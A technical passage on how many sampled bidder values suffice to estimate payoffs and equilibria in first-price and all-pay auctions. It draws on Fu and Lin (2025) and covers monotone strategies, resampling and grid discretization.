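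Fu and Lin (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate Bidders in Non-Truthful Auctions*, answer this for first-price, all-pay and similar auctions with $n$ bidders whose values are independent and lie between 0 and $H$. Their main interest is in a mediator who recommends bids, but the result also covers Bayes-Nash equilibria. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a sample of size

$$m=O\!\left(\frac{H^2}{\varepsilon^2}\Big[n\log n\,\log\frac H\varepsilon+\log\frac n\delta\Big]\right)$$

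estimates every bidder's interim payoff to within $\varepsilon$, for all nondecreasing bidding strategies at once. An $\varepsilon'$-equilibrium under the estimated prior is then an $(\varepsilon'+2\varepsilon)$-equilibrium under the true one. One $\varepsilon$ covers the error in the payoff from following the strategy and the other covers the error in the payoff from deviating.

With two bidders, a bid against a nondecreasing strategy wins when the rival's value is below some cutoff, so estimating payoffs only requires estimating the distribution function of values. With 10,000 sampled values, the estimate is within 0.014 of the true function everywhere with 95% probability, by a standard inequality. If values lie in $[0,1]$, the gain from deviating is then at most 0.028 larger under the true distribution than under the estimated one.

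Without the restriction to nondecreasing strategies, no finite sample is enough. A rival with a uniformly distributed value could bid 0 at every value in the sample and 1 everywhere else. Any positive bid would then win against the sampled values, but almost none would win in the actual auction. This can't happen with a nondecreasing strategy, because two cut points divide a rival's $m$ sampled values into those that lead to a lower bid, an equal bid and a higher one. That leaves at most $(m+1)^2$ patterns to check for each rival. The restriction excludes little, because Fu and Lin show that equilibrium strategies in these auctions are nondecreasing, except possibly at values that never win. They also show that the sample size must grow at least in proportion to $n/\varepsilon^2$, so their bound is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors.

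Each draw in the sample lists one value for every bidder, and with continuous values no number appears twice. If we used the list of draws as the prior, each bidder could work out the others' values exactly from their own. Fu and Lin avoid this false correlation by drawing each bidder's value independently from that bidder's values in the sample.

Strategies that are not monotone cause less trouble on a fixed grid, because the bidding rule treats all values in a cell alike. With $K$ cells and $m$ draws, the absolute errors in the estimated row sums add up to at most $\sqrt{K/m}$ on average. For 64 cells and 10,000 draws this bound is 0.08, so if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the errors change a bidder's interim payoff against one rival by at most 0.04 on average. Correlated values are much harder, because the analyst must also estimate the weights in the payoff formula. For two bidders the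 joint prior has 4,096 cells, and the same bound rises to 0.64.
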